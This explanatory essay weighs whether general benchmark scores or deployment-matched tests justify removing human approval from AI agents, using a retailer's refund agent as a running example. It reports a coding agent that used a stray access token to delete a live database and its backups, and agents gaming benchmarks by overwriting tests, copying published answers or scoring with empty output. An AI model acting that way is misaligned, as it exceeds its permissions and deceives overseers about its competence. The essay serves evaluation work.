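# Matching Benchmarks to the Deployment Scope of AI Agents Before Extending Their Autonomy

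## Agents, benchmarks and the scope of a deployment

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment system. Companies use agents to write software, process invoices, book travel and answer customers. Some agents must wait for a person's approval before they act, and others run on their own. A company that wants to drop the approval step needs evidence that the agent can work reliably without it. The most readily available evidence is usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's performance.

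A retailer might have a customer-service agent that looks up orders. Staff approve every refund, and the owner is considering letting the agent issue refunds without approval. A new version of the agent scores higher on a benchmark than the old one, and the owner wants to know whether that is enough to justify removing the approval step.

### Model, harness and tools

People in the field disagree on what counts as an agent. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a summary of a Brookings Institution workshop, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report that some definitions are based on tool use, others on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and others on continual learning. They prefer to ask what functions a system can perform and how it can fail, which seems more useful to know before granting it a permission.

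Researchers disagree less about an agent's parts. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a large language model with software around it. The model produces text, and one piece of software translates that text into actions. For example, a line naming the order database and an order number becomes a database query. Another piece collects the results and feeds them to the model, which then produces the next step. Many agents repeat this cycle of planning, acting and observing until they finish. Further software manages memory, meaning which earlier material the model sees again. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is all the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory and limits.

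A program that contains a language model is not necessarily an agent. In what Reid and colleagues call a workflow, a developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, even if a model carries out some of them. An agent's next step depends on how the model interprets the last result. Agents therefore handle variety better than workflows but are harder to predict.

An agent's behaviour therefore depends on the combination of model and harness, not on the model alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and model working together. For example, Anthropic found that condensing the record of earlier work was not enough to get strong performance from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks. The harness had to clear the record altogether and give a fresh run a note on the state of the work. Someone who tested the same model without those resets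 would have measured a worse agent.

A defect in the harness can also inflate a model's score. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic engineer compared two models on a task that involved database queries. The newer model scored higher, but much of the improvement disappeared when the engineer fixed a defect in the harness. The newer model tended to limit the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid the defect. Much of the original gap therefore reflected a real difference in how the models wrote queries, but not one the comparison was meant to measure.

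### From task to score

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. For an older language model, the dataset could be a list of questions with answers. An agent needs somewhere to act, so its benchmark also supplies an environment, such as a mock shop with customers, orders and a refund policy.

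Anthropic defines the usual terms for evaluating agents. A task specifies the starting inputs and what counts as success. Each attempt at the task is a trial, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies between runs. The transcript records everything in the trial, including tool calls. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, which can differ from what the agent reports in the transcript. For example, an agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the transcript or the outcome.

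In one of Anthropic's worked examples, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up. A check on the final state determines whether the support ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another grader searches the transcript for calls that verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation. The conversation is limited to ten turns. The evaluator can require every grader to pass, or can set a threshold for their weighted total. The headline score is the average over all tasks.

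The choice between those two rules matters because, under weighted marks, an agent could skip the identity check and make up the lost points by being polite, depending on the weights. An owner who sees only the headline score cannot tell whether the agent skipped the check.

Graders can also fail a solution that may be good. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking task in the customer-service benchmark τ2-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark marked the attempt as a failure, though Anthropic considers the solution better for the user. It may have been, but an airline might disagree, and so might a retailer about to give its agent control of refunds.

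*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "operational context" for the conditions under which a test is run: how the evaluator accesses the system, its settings, its auxiliary tools, its limits on text or queries, and the hardware. Two teams' scores on the same benchmark can look comparable when they aren't, because the teams ran it under different conditions.

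### Scope, reach and autonomy

A deployment's scope is the set of tasks, tools, permissions, data, users and run lengths that the owner intends for the agent. Its reach is everything the agent can affect through its tools, permissions and connections, whether or not anyone intended it. If an agent deployed to answer billing questions holds credentials that also let it delete accounts, deleting accounts is within its reach but outside its scope.

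Researchers usually call these possibilities affordances. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, defines a system's available affordances as its "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world". It distinguishes affordances from capabilities, which are the behaviours the system could exhibit, and recommends auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances. Giving the retailer's agent a refund tool would be such a change, and so would giving it a password with broader access, which is much easier to do without noticing.

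A case from April 2026 shows how far an agent's reach can exceed its scope. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, relays the account of Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and its backups. Crane had understood the token to be for managing web domains. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting provider Railway, reproduces the command, a single request that carried the token and named the storage volume to delete.

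When some commenters told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age, which also reports that Railway later recovered the company's more recent data. Crane's reply fairly describes what he intended, but an agent's reach includes whatever it can find and use. A benchmark of routine coding tasks would have been a poor way to discover that reach, because the problem came from a forgotten file and a powerful token, which a benchmark's environment contains only if somebody puts them there.

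An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must be involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats this as a design decision that developers can make independently of the agent's capability. An agent that does very well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. An agent with only a calculator has little power to affect anything, but its autonomy is high if it runs in the background all day, unsupervised. The paper grades autonomy by the role left to the user, from operator down to observer.

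The retailer can change the agent's autonomy without changing the model, the harness or the refund tool, by changing whether staff must approve refunds before they are paid. A more capable model does not oblige the owner to remove that approval step. While staff approve refunds, customers experience the combined error rate of the agent and the staff, so the owner may never have seen the agent's error rate alone.

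### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists had to work out what they could conclude from a test score long before AI agents existed. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. The committee's report introduced the term "construct validity", and two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The paper distinguishes several ways in which a test can be valid, three of which matter here.

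Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict results outside the test. The investigator gives the test, later measures the outcome of interest, and computes the correlation between the two. The content of the test may be irrelevant. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

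Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks cover the whole range of the ability or job being tested. To establish it, the tester defines that range and samples from it systematically. This doesn't require a correlation, but the tester has to know what the job consists of.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. It becomes important when no outside result or list of tasks fully defines the quality being tested. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation can be used to predict sweating without further interpretation. But someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to gather other evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition. Correlations with ratings of tenseness would support the anxiety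 reading, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims would count against ambition.

Later theory combined the three types of validity. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) credits the psychologist Samuel Messick with the argument that construct validity includes the other two, which serve as kinds of evidence for it. Separating them is still useful when deciding an agent's permissions, because a test can fail on one and pass on another.

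Raji and colleagues applied the idea to AI benchmarks that claimed to measure general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold an odd assortment of things, with one room devoted to carrots, and a last door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues saw the same logic in ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, and GLUE, one for understanding language. Both were finite collections of whatever was convenient to gather, yet researchers treated success on them as progress towards general vision or language understanding. Raji and colleagues disputed the claim to generality, not the usefulness of benchmarks. They also note that buyers in the 1960s used benchmarks to choose between computers, a modest purpose rather close to the retailer's.

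The problem has persisted since those two benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem statistically by ranking 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measure different things, rankings on two reasoning benchmarks should agree more closely than rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. Rankings on one social-bias benchmark agreed more closely with those on the reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. The study left out tasks with more than one turn, so the results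 may differ for agents. The findings give the retailer's owner little reason to trust a benchmark's label, although they could support the use of general scores, because they are consistent with a broad ability that shows up in many tests.

Each of the three kinds of validity raises a practical question about the refund decision. The owner would want to know whether a "customer service" score reflects sound handling of cases or mostly politeness, whether the test includes any refunds, such as late, partial or fraudulent ones, and whether agents with higher scores go on to make fewer wrong payments. The owner can't learn any of this from the overall score, because it is an average. If most of the tasks are order lookups, the score can rise while performance on refunds stays flat or gets worse.

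Reid and colleagues warn against inferring how well a language model handles refunds from its general competence, as one might with a human clerk. They call these models' abilities "spiky" because an agent might summarise market trends flawlessly and be unable to read a graph reliably. A higher overall score therefore does not show whether the agent has become better at refunds, and people disagree about what the owner should ask for instead.

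One view is that good general benchmark scores are enough to justify extending an agent's autonomy, because a model that improves across many tasks has probably improved at this one too. Another is that the tests must match the deployment, using the retailer's own tools and policies and including difficult customers. A third, more demanding view is that the tests must cover everything the agent can reach, including what nobody intends it to touch. The fourth is that the decision should rest on the agent's record in use, with the owner extending its autonomy one stage at a time and reducing it if the evidence becomes unfavorable.

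## The case for relying on general benchmark scores

An owner who relies on general scores is betting that a model that has improved at many tasks has also improved at handling refunds. The bet relies on a model's abilities tending to improve together, so the benchmark doesn't have to resemble a shop.

There is decent evidence that different measures of AI capability move together. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits trend lines to four measures. Three of them sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those three were a general index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the "time horizon" of the nonprofit evaluator METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. The three measures draw on rather similar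 tasks, so some of the agreement may come from the tests and not from the models.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted success on individual coding tasks, including tasks from benchmarks they had kept out of their data. They gave each language model and each harness an ability score, added the two scores, and subtracted the task's estimated difficulty. The predictions beat a baseline that used only the model's average success rate. But the method works only when both the model and the harness already appear in the data, so it can't cover a retailer that wrote its own harness.

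Cost is another argument for general scores. One model may run in thousands of companies, and few can build a good test suite. Even running an existing one is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, at $163, and the highest at $1,600. A company with its own suite also has to pay someone to write the tasks, the mock environment and the graders.

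Test suites also go out of date. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor in September. In June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities, and a retailer is unlikely to build tests that do better.

The argument from ageing is weaker than it looks, however. Once all models pass a suite, it is no longer useful for comparing them, but a retailer can still use it to check that its agent handles refunds correctly. The retailer's suite is more likely to become outdated because its policies and tools change, and general benchmarks don't help with that.

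Builders of general indexes do not argue that a high score should earn an agent wider permissions, though this view is easier to find in practice. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added only a few tests of its own. But METR was judging the model's ability to do AI research, not whether anyone should drop an approval step. Anthropic uses the phrase "deployment overhang" to mean that people give models less autonomy than the models could handle, which would be a reason to extend autonomy sooner.

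### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-developed general score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original version.

Epoch AI first rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero. It then estimates three quantities: a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The formula that connects them is

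expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

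Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If one model was tested on benchmarks X and Y and another on Y and Z, their results on Y link X and Z. Epoch AI estimates all the quantities together and scales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11, 2026, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within a week, but that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong tried them on the group's own work.

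By the formula, a five-point gain would raise a model's score from 50% to about 60% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, and to about 74% on one with ARC-AGI's. The retailer can't make this calculation for refunds because nobody has estimated the difficulty or slope of its refund requests. To estimate them, the owner would have to run several models with known ECI scores on a set of refund cases, which amounts to building a test for the deployment.

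A single overall score can also rank models in the wrong order for a particular job. Lee reported earlier values in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* in which GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so a software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for programming.

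*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a starker mismatch between people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse pattern. No single scale can reproduce both patterns, so this version of the index uses four.

The testing company Artificial Analysis offers a compromise. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for fields such as law and finance, which weight general abilities by how often each comes up in that field's work. The company concedes that the indexes may not apply directly to every use. An index weighted towards customer service would suit the retailer better than the ECI, but it still wouldn't include the retailer's refund policy.

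### Predicting agent scores from short questions

Agent benchmarks are slow and expensive to run, whereas most older benchmarks consist of short questions that a model answers in one go. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether general ability predicts success as an agent by checking whether 100 of those short questions could predict a model's score on an agent benchmark.

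The researchers had results for 14 models on 19 of the cheaper benchmarks and on four agent benchmarks. Three of the agent benchmarks involve software, and the fourth, GAIA, tests a general assistant that browses the web to answer questions. For each agent benchmark, the researchers looked for the 100 short questions that best predicted models' scores on it. They picked some questions because models that did well on them also ranked high on the agent benchmark. Others also had to reflect the main patterns of difference between models across the full pool of questions. A linear regression then converted a model's results on the 100 questions into a predicted score.

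To check the method, the researchers left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the omitted model's score. The predictions were off by 3.80 percentage points on average. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual scores was about 0.81, where 1 means they rank the models identically. PACE picked the better of two models 84% of the time, at less than a hundredth of the cost of a full agent evaluation.

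The average error makes the method look slightly better than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were off by only 2.09 points on average, yet the rank correlation was 0.67, the lowest of the four. The models' real scores were probably so close together that small errors changed their ranking. If so, guessing the same score for every model would also have produced a small error.

Of the 100 questions that PACE chose for SWE-bench Verified, 65 test visual understanding, even though the benchmark asks for code repairs and involves no pictures. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding questions, so the visual ones did more to separate them. Cronbach and Meehl's block test likewise had predictive validity but little content validity. Such a proxy depends on new models resembling the old ones, and Song and colleagues warn that its error may grow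 for models with a different architecture or training method. It would presumably also fail if a developer trained a model on visual puzzles without improving its coding.

PACE predicts scores on other benchmarks, not the quality of work in use. All the agents in the study ran in the same harness, so it doesn't show whether the predictions hold in a company's own harness. An error of 3.80 points hardly affects a choice between models that score 60% and 75%. But if the retailer can tolerate 2% of refunds going wrong, and an estimated success rate of 98% is four points too high, then 6% of refunds go wrong, three times the limit.

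This result is compatible with *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), despite an apparent conflict. That review of 27 papers concluded that competence at sub-skills does not reliably add up to success at a whole task. One of its examples, now quite old, is a 2024 study in which GPT-4 met every constraint on a travel plan only 0.6% of the time, though it met individual constraints far more often. But a model that is better at the sub-skills will usually be better at the whole task, so the ranking carries over even if every model does much worse at the whole task than at the sub-skills.

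### Ranking and absolute success

Ndzomga's March 2026 paper compared how well a subset of a benchmark's tasks predicts agents' rankings and their absolute scores on the full set. It covers eight agent benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. Some of the tests were deliberately hard, such as predicting results for agents that used a harness absent from the data or for agents that joined the leaderboard later.

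With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, the average Spearman rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every kind of test. Absolute scores were harder to predict. Ndzomga measured those predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.90 when a single agent was missing from the data and 0.65 when a whole harness was missing. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² fell below zero for a new harness, while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

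Rankings remain reliable because many distortions affect all the agents alike. If a new harness lowers every agent's score by ten points, a prediction of their scores will be wrong by ten points, but their order won't change.

The finding is limited because seven of the eight benchmarks included only two harnesses each. The study also compares part of a benchmark with the whole of the same benchmark, so it doesn't show that the order would hold in a deployment such as a shop.

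A ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but deciding whether to grant an agent autonomy requires comparing it with a standard. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to issue refunds. A staff check costs 1 dollar per refund and catches every mistake, while an uncaught wrong refund costs 40 dollars on average. Dropping the check saves money only if the agent gets fewer than one refund in 40 (2.5%) wrong. A new model that cuts the error rate from 8% to 4% ranks above the old one but still fails that standard. If the rates were 2% and 1%, the ranking would be the same, but both models would meet the standard.

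Ndzomga makes the same distinction, recommending that new agents be tested only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, but advising against this method where "absolute capability claims are needed". The method cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, and tasks of medium difficulty reveal the most about which agent is better. But an owner who is about to stop checking an agent's refunds also needs to know how often it gets easy ones wrong, and the method leaves out the tasks that nearly every agent passes.

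Rankings are more useful when the agent already has the permission. If the retailer's agent has been issuing refunds on its own with an acceptable, measured error rate, its replacement only has to do at least as well. A higher score is then fair evidence for keeping the permission through the upgrade, if the score reflects the kind of work involved. The new model could still make fewer but more expensive mistakes.

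### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

A task is well specified when its instructions are complete and it is clear what counts as success. On November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on such tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate does not compare progress on well-specified tasks with progress on vaguer ones.

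The estimate rests on a general score, which Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) identifies as AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated a 1.9-fold increase in pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If competitors do tune their models to benchmarks, comparing scores across companies is risky.

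METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Even if the estimate is accepted, it may not extend to messier work because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

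METR's better-known measure has the same bias. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks designed to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. Developers can use the same checks to train a model on such tasks by trial and error. This training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to become apparent, so progress on judgment could plausibly be slower.

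The results so far fit that explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had seen something similar in June, when Claude Mythos 5 solved software problems that no public model METR had tested could solve, but chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

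A general index consists largely of questions with checkable answers, so a gain on it is weaker evidence about loosely specified work. Models may still be improving at that work.

Some refund requests can be decided by policy alone, while others require judgment. If a customer returns an unworn coat within 30 days with the receipt, the policy gives a clear answer, and the owner can reasonably expect a model with much higher scores to handle the request better. If a regular customer reports that a lamp arrived broken and sends a blurry photo, someone has to decide whether to believe the customer. The owner has much less reason to expect a model's progress in mathematics and coding to help with that decision, and these are probably the refunds that staff most need to check.

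## The case for testing what the deployment relies on

People who favour matched testing say a score should count towards more autonomy only if the test covers the range of work the agent will do on its own and passing it requires the ability that the work depends on. An owner can learn something about how an agent would handle the broken lamp only if the test includes similar cases that the agent can't pass without weighing the customer's evidence.

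The approval step is there to catch the agent's mistakes. Once the owner drops it, the test score is the main reason to think that the agent makes few of them. If the test contained no refunds, or if an agent could pass the refund cases without reading the policy, the owner has removed a working check even though the agent never showed that it could handle refunds according to the policy.

The two conditions can fail separately. Adding a hundred refund cases to a test doesn't help if an agent can pass most of them by refusing every request. An owner can spot missing tasks by reading through the test, but discovering that an agent can pass for the wrong reasons usually requires reading transcripts or deliberately trying to cheat the test.

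### Work that the test leaves out

The coverage condition can be demanding in public offices. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used seven theories from the study of public administration to derive six criteria, by their count, which they scored under five headings. A benchmark's tasks should depend on one another, as the steps of an office procedure do. The tasks and data should be realistic. The work should occur in the public sector or face the same legal demands. The results should include the cost of running the agent and fairness, meaning how performance differs between groups of people.

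The researchers collected 1,304 papers by searching for the words "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent". They used a language model to pick out the papers that introduced a new agent benchmark and assess them against the criteria, after refining its instructions by comparing its labels with their own on a sample of 54 papers. No benchmark met all the criteria, and only eight tested a connected process specific to the public sector. About a fifth of the papers reported cost, and 1.9% reported fairness.

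That zero is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it seems, because only one paper in the set reported both cost and fairness. Those two requirements excluded every other paper, regardless of its relevance to public-sector work. A benchmark that omits running costs could still be a good test of whether an agent decides benefit claims correctly. The language model's ratings were also uneven. They matched the researchers' perfectly on cost but poorly on whether a benchmark tested a connected process, where the model passed about three times the share of papers that the researchers did. This leniency makes it less likely that the zero came from wrongly rejected papers, though the model was stricter than the researchers on public-sector relevance. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest using the criteria as a scale, where a benchmark that meets more of them gives stronger evidence. This seems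 better than using them as a pass-or-fail test.

Their account of realism is more useful to the retailer. They say that, besides containing realistic tasks, the set as a whole should reflect how often each kind of task comes up and cover every step of the process. They cite studies of two failures in automated government, the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS system for unemployment claims. The studies blamed too much emphasis on the decision and too little on the steps before and after it. To handle a refund, an agent has to find the right order, confirm who the customer is, read the policy, decide, pay the right amount once and record the payment. An agent that decides correctly but pays twice would pass a test of the decision alone.

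However, a test that matches the real mix of work contains few examples of rare cases. If one refund request in 200 is fraudulent, a representative test of 200 requests contains about one fraud, which is far too few to show how well the agent handles fraud. An owner would want many more fraudulent requests in the test, scored separately so that they don't distort the average.

The review by Bean and colleagues found similar gaps well beyond government work. Rystrøm and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that review, draw from it four features of a good benchmark: a precise definition of the ability, tasks sampled from realistic situations, measures that go beyond accuracy, and statistics that separate real improvements from noise. They add that nearly half of recent benchmarks combine a small set of real examples with a large number written by language models. If a retailer built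 its benchmark this way, the refund requests in it would probably be clearer and more complete than the ones customers send.

Benchmarks sometimes leave out a whole subject. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, so such benchmarks are a poor basis for deciding how much oversight to remove.

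### Passing without the ability

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used two conditions to check ten popular agent benchmarks for tasks and grading that could mislead. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the grader's verdict matches whether the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated task validity, and seven violated outcome validity. All ten also had gaps in how they reported results.

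The researchers turned their experience into a checklist for people who build or use benchmarks. It has 43 items, according to their summary of the work, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. Some concern the tasks, such as whether the evaluator has cleared all traces of the previous task and whether the agent can access the answers. Others concern grading, such as whether an agent can pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer. The rest concern what a benchmark's developers should disclose.

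Their best-known example comes from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ2-bench. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent is supposed to recognise this and decline, so the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so it scored 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent running GPT-4o. In the retail section, only 6% of the tasks are impossible.

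A retailer could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose the owner writes 100 refund cases, 60 of which deserve a refund, and grades only whether the money went out. An agent that pays everybody scores 60%, and one that pays nobody scores 40%. A real agent that scores 70% may have learned little about the policy. The owner could instead write the cases in pairs that differ in one decisive fact, such as a return on day 29 and a return on day 31 under a 30-day limit, and give credit only when the agent gets both right. Both the agent that pays everybody and the one that pays nobody would then score zero. The owner can quickly run these two trivial agents through any refund test and use their scores as a baseline for the real agent's.

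The other flaws varied. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the same computer as the agent. Without the password, an agent could still see the names of the files inside, overwrite them with a test that always passes, and get a perfect score without doing any work. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, asked for the duration of a route and accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the right answer was 63. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the values in its test data but not the data's shape, so it missed errors that would appear with other shapes.

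Benchmark flaws can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, relied partly on live websites. By the time of the study, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, making one leading agent's score on that section 28 percentage points too low. An owner who relied on that score might have kept an approval step the agent no longer needed.

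These error figures measure two different things. SWE-Lancer's 100% and τ-bench's 38% are scores an agent could get by exploiting the benchmark's flaw, whether or not any agent on the leaderboard had done so. The OSWorld error, like a 31-point overestimate for KernelBench, appeared in the results of real systems. The SWE-Lancer flaw therefore doesn't show that published SWE-Lancer scores were worthless. Determining whether they were requires checking what the agents did.

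Consistent grading doesn't remove the problem. Caban imagines a grader that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris". It will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. He cites a study by Gurram that compared a grader of this kind with human judges, using a coefficient that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The grader's agreement with each of two judges was 0.049, while the judges' agreement with each other was 0.835.

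### From a shortcut to a misleading score

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell whether a shortcut in a benchmark changed a score or merely existed. The paper defines a benchmark's protocol as everything between the task and the score: the environment, the information an agent can obtain, the scoring rule, and any checks on how the agent earned its credit. A protocol is valid if an agent still needs the intended ability to succeed.

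They break a failure of validity into three steps. The first is exposure, when the protocol makes available something the task was meant to withhold, such as an answer file. The agent then exploits it to improve its score. Finally, the score misleads people who read it as a measure of the intended ability. An agent may open an answer file without using what it finds, and its score is then still sound. A score can also mislead without any exploitation, for example if a faulty grader gives full marks to an empty submission.

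Shao and colleagues measure the damage with what they call the mislead gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score an agent gets with the shortcut, and S_intended is its score on the same task without it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The program that generated the data listed the variables in causal order, with causes before effects. A method that assumed this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without the assumption. The gap of 0.621 is nearly the whole score, yet nothing in the submitted code looks like cheating.

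To find such cases, the researchers built HackDetect, which examines the records of a run after it has finished. A language model looks for each of the three steps and must cite the log entry, file or grading record that supports its finding. In a comparison with human labels on 53 runs, HackDetect was right 94% of the time when it reported a misleading score, but it found only 76% of the cases that people had identified, so its counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

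The researchers audited 2,385 run records, or traces, from 15 benchmarks. Two benchmarks had very high rates of misleading scores. In Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 331 of 494 traces (67.0%) had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the paper containing the solution and copied from it. In AutoLab, 24 of 36 did (66.7%). No other group of traces exceeded 21.7%, and five had no cases. Outside Frontier Science, the audit found 100 cases in 1,891 traces, or about 5%, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen suspicious-looking traces from five of the benchmarks.

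The 67% rate for Frontier Science covers only the 494 traces from runs that passed. The two models made 960 attempts, so about a third of all attempts both passed and had a misleading score. But 67% is the relevant figure for an owner looking at a list of successes.

Four of the five groups without any cases of cheating were internal test suites, and the paper comes partly from a team at the technology company Tencent. Private suites may be harder to cheat on because their answers aren't on the web. That would be good news for a retailer that writes its own refund tests, although another internal suite had three cases of cheating in 300 traces.

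The gap ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 in the five comparisons where the researchers could calculate it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. The largest gap came from a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission. The developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, had reported two of the others, and Shao and colleagues constructed the probe that produced the causal-order case. The five gaps therefore show how much a shortcut can add when it works, but provide little evidence of how much a typical score is inflated.

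Whether a shortcut matters also depends on what the reader wants to infer from the score. A research department's agent that finds a published solution to a problem has done its job well. Its score misleads only a reader who takes it as proof that the agent could solve a problem nobody has solved. For an autonomy decision, the practical question is whether the shortcut will still be available at work. A refund agent working in the shop can still look up how staff settled an identical case last month, so that shortcut is welcome, but it will have no grader's answer file to read.

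### Models differ in how often they cheat

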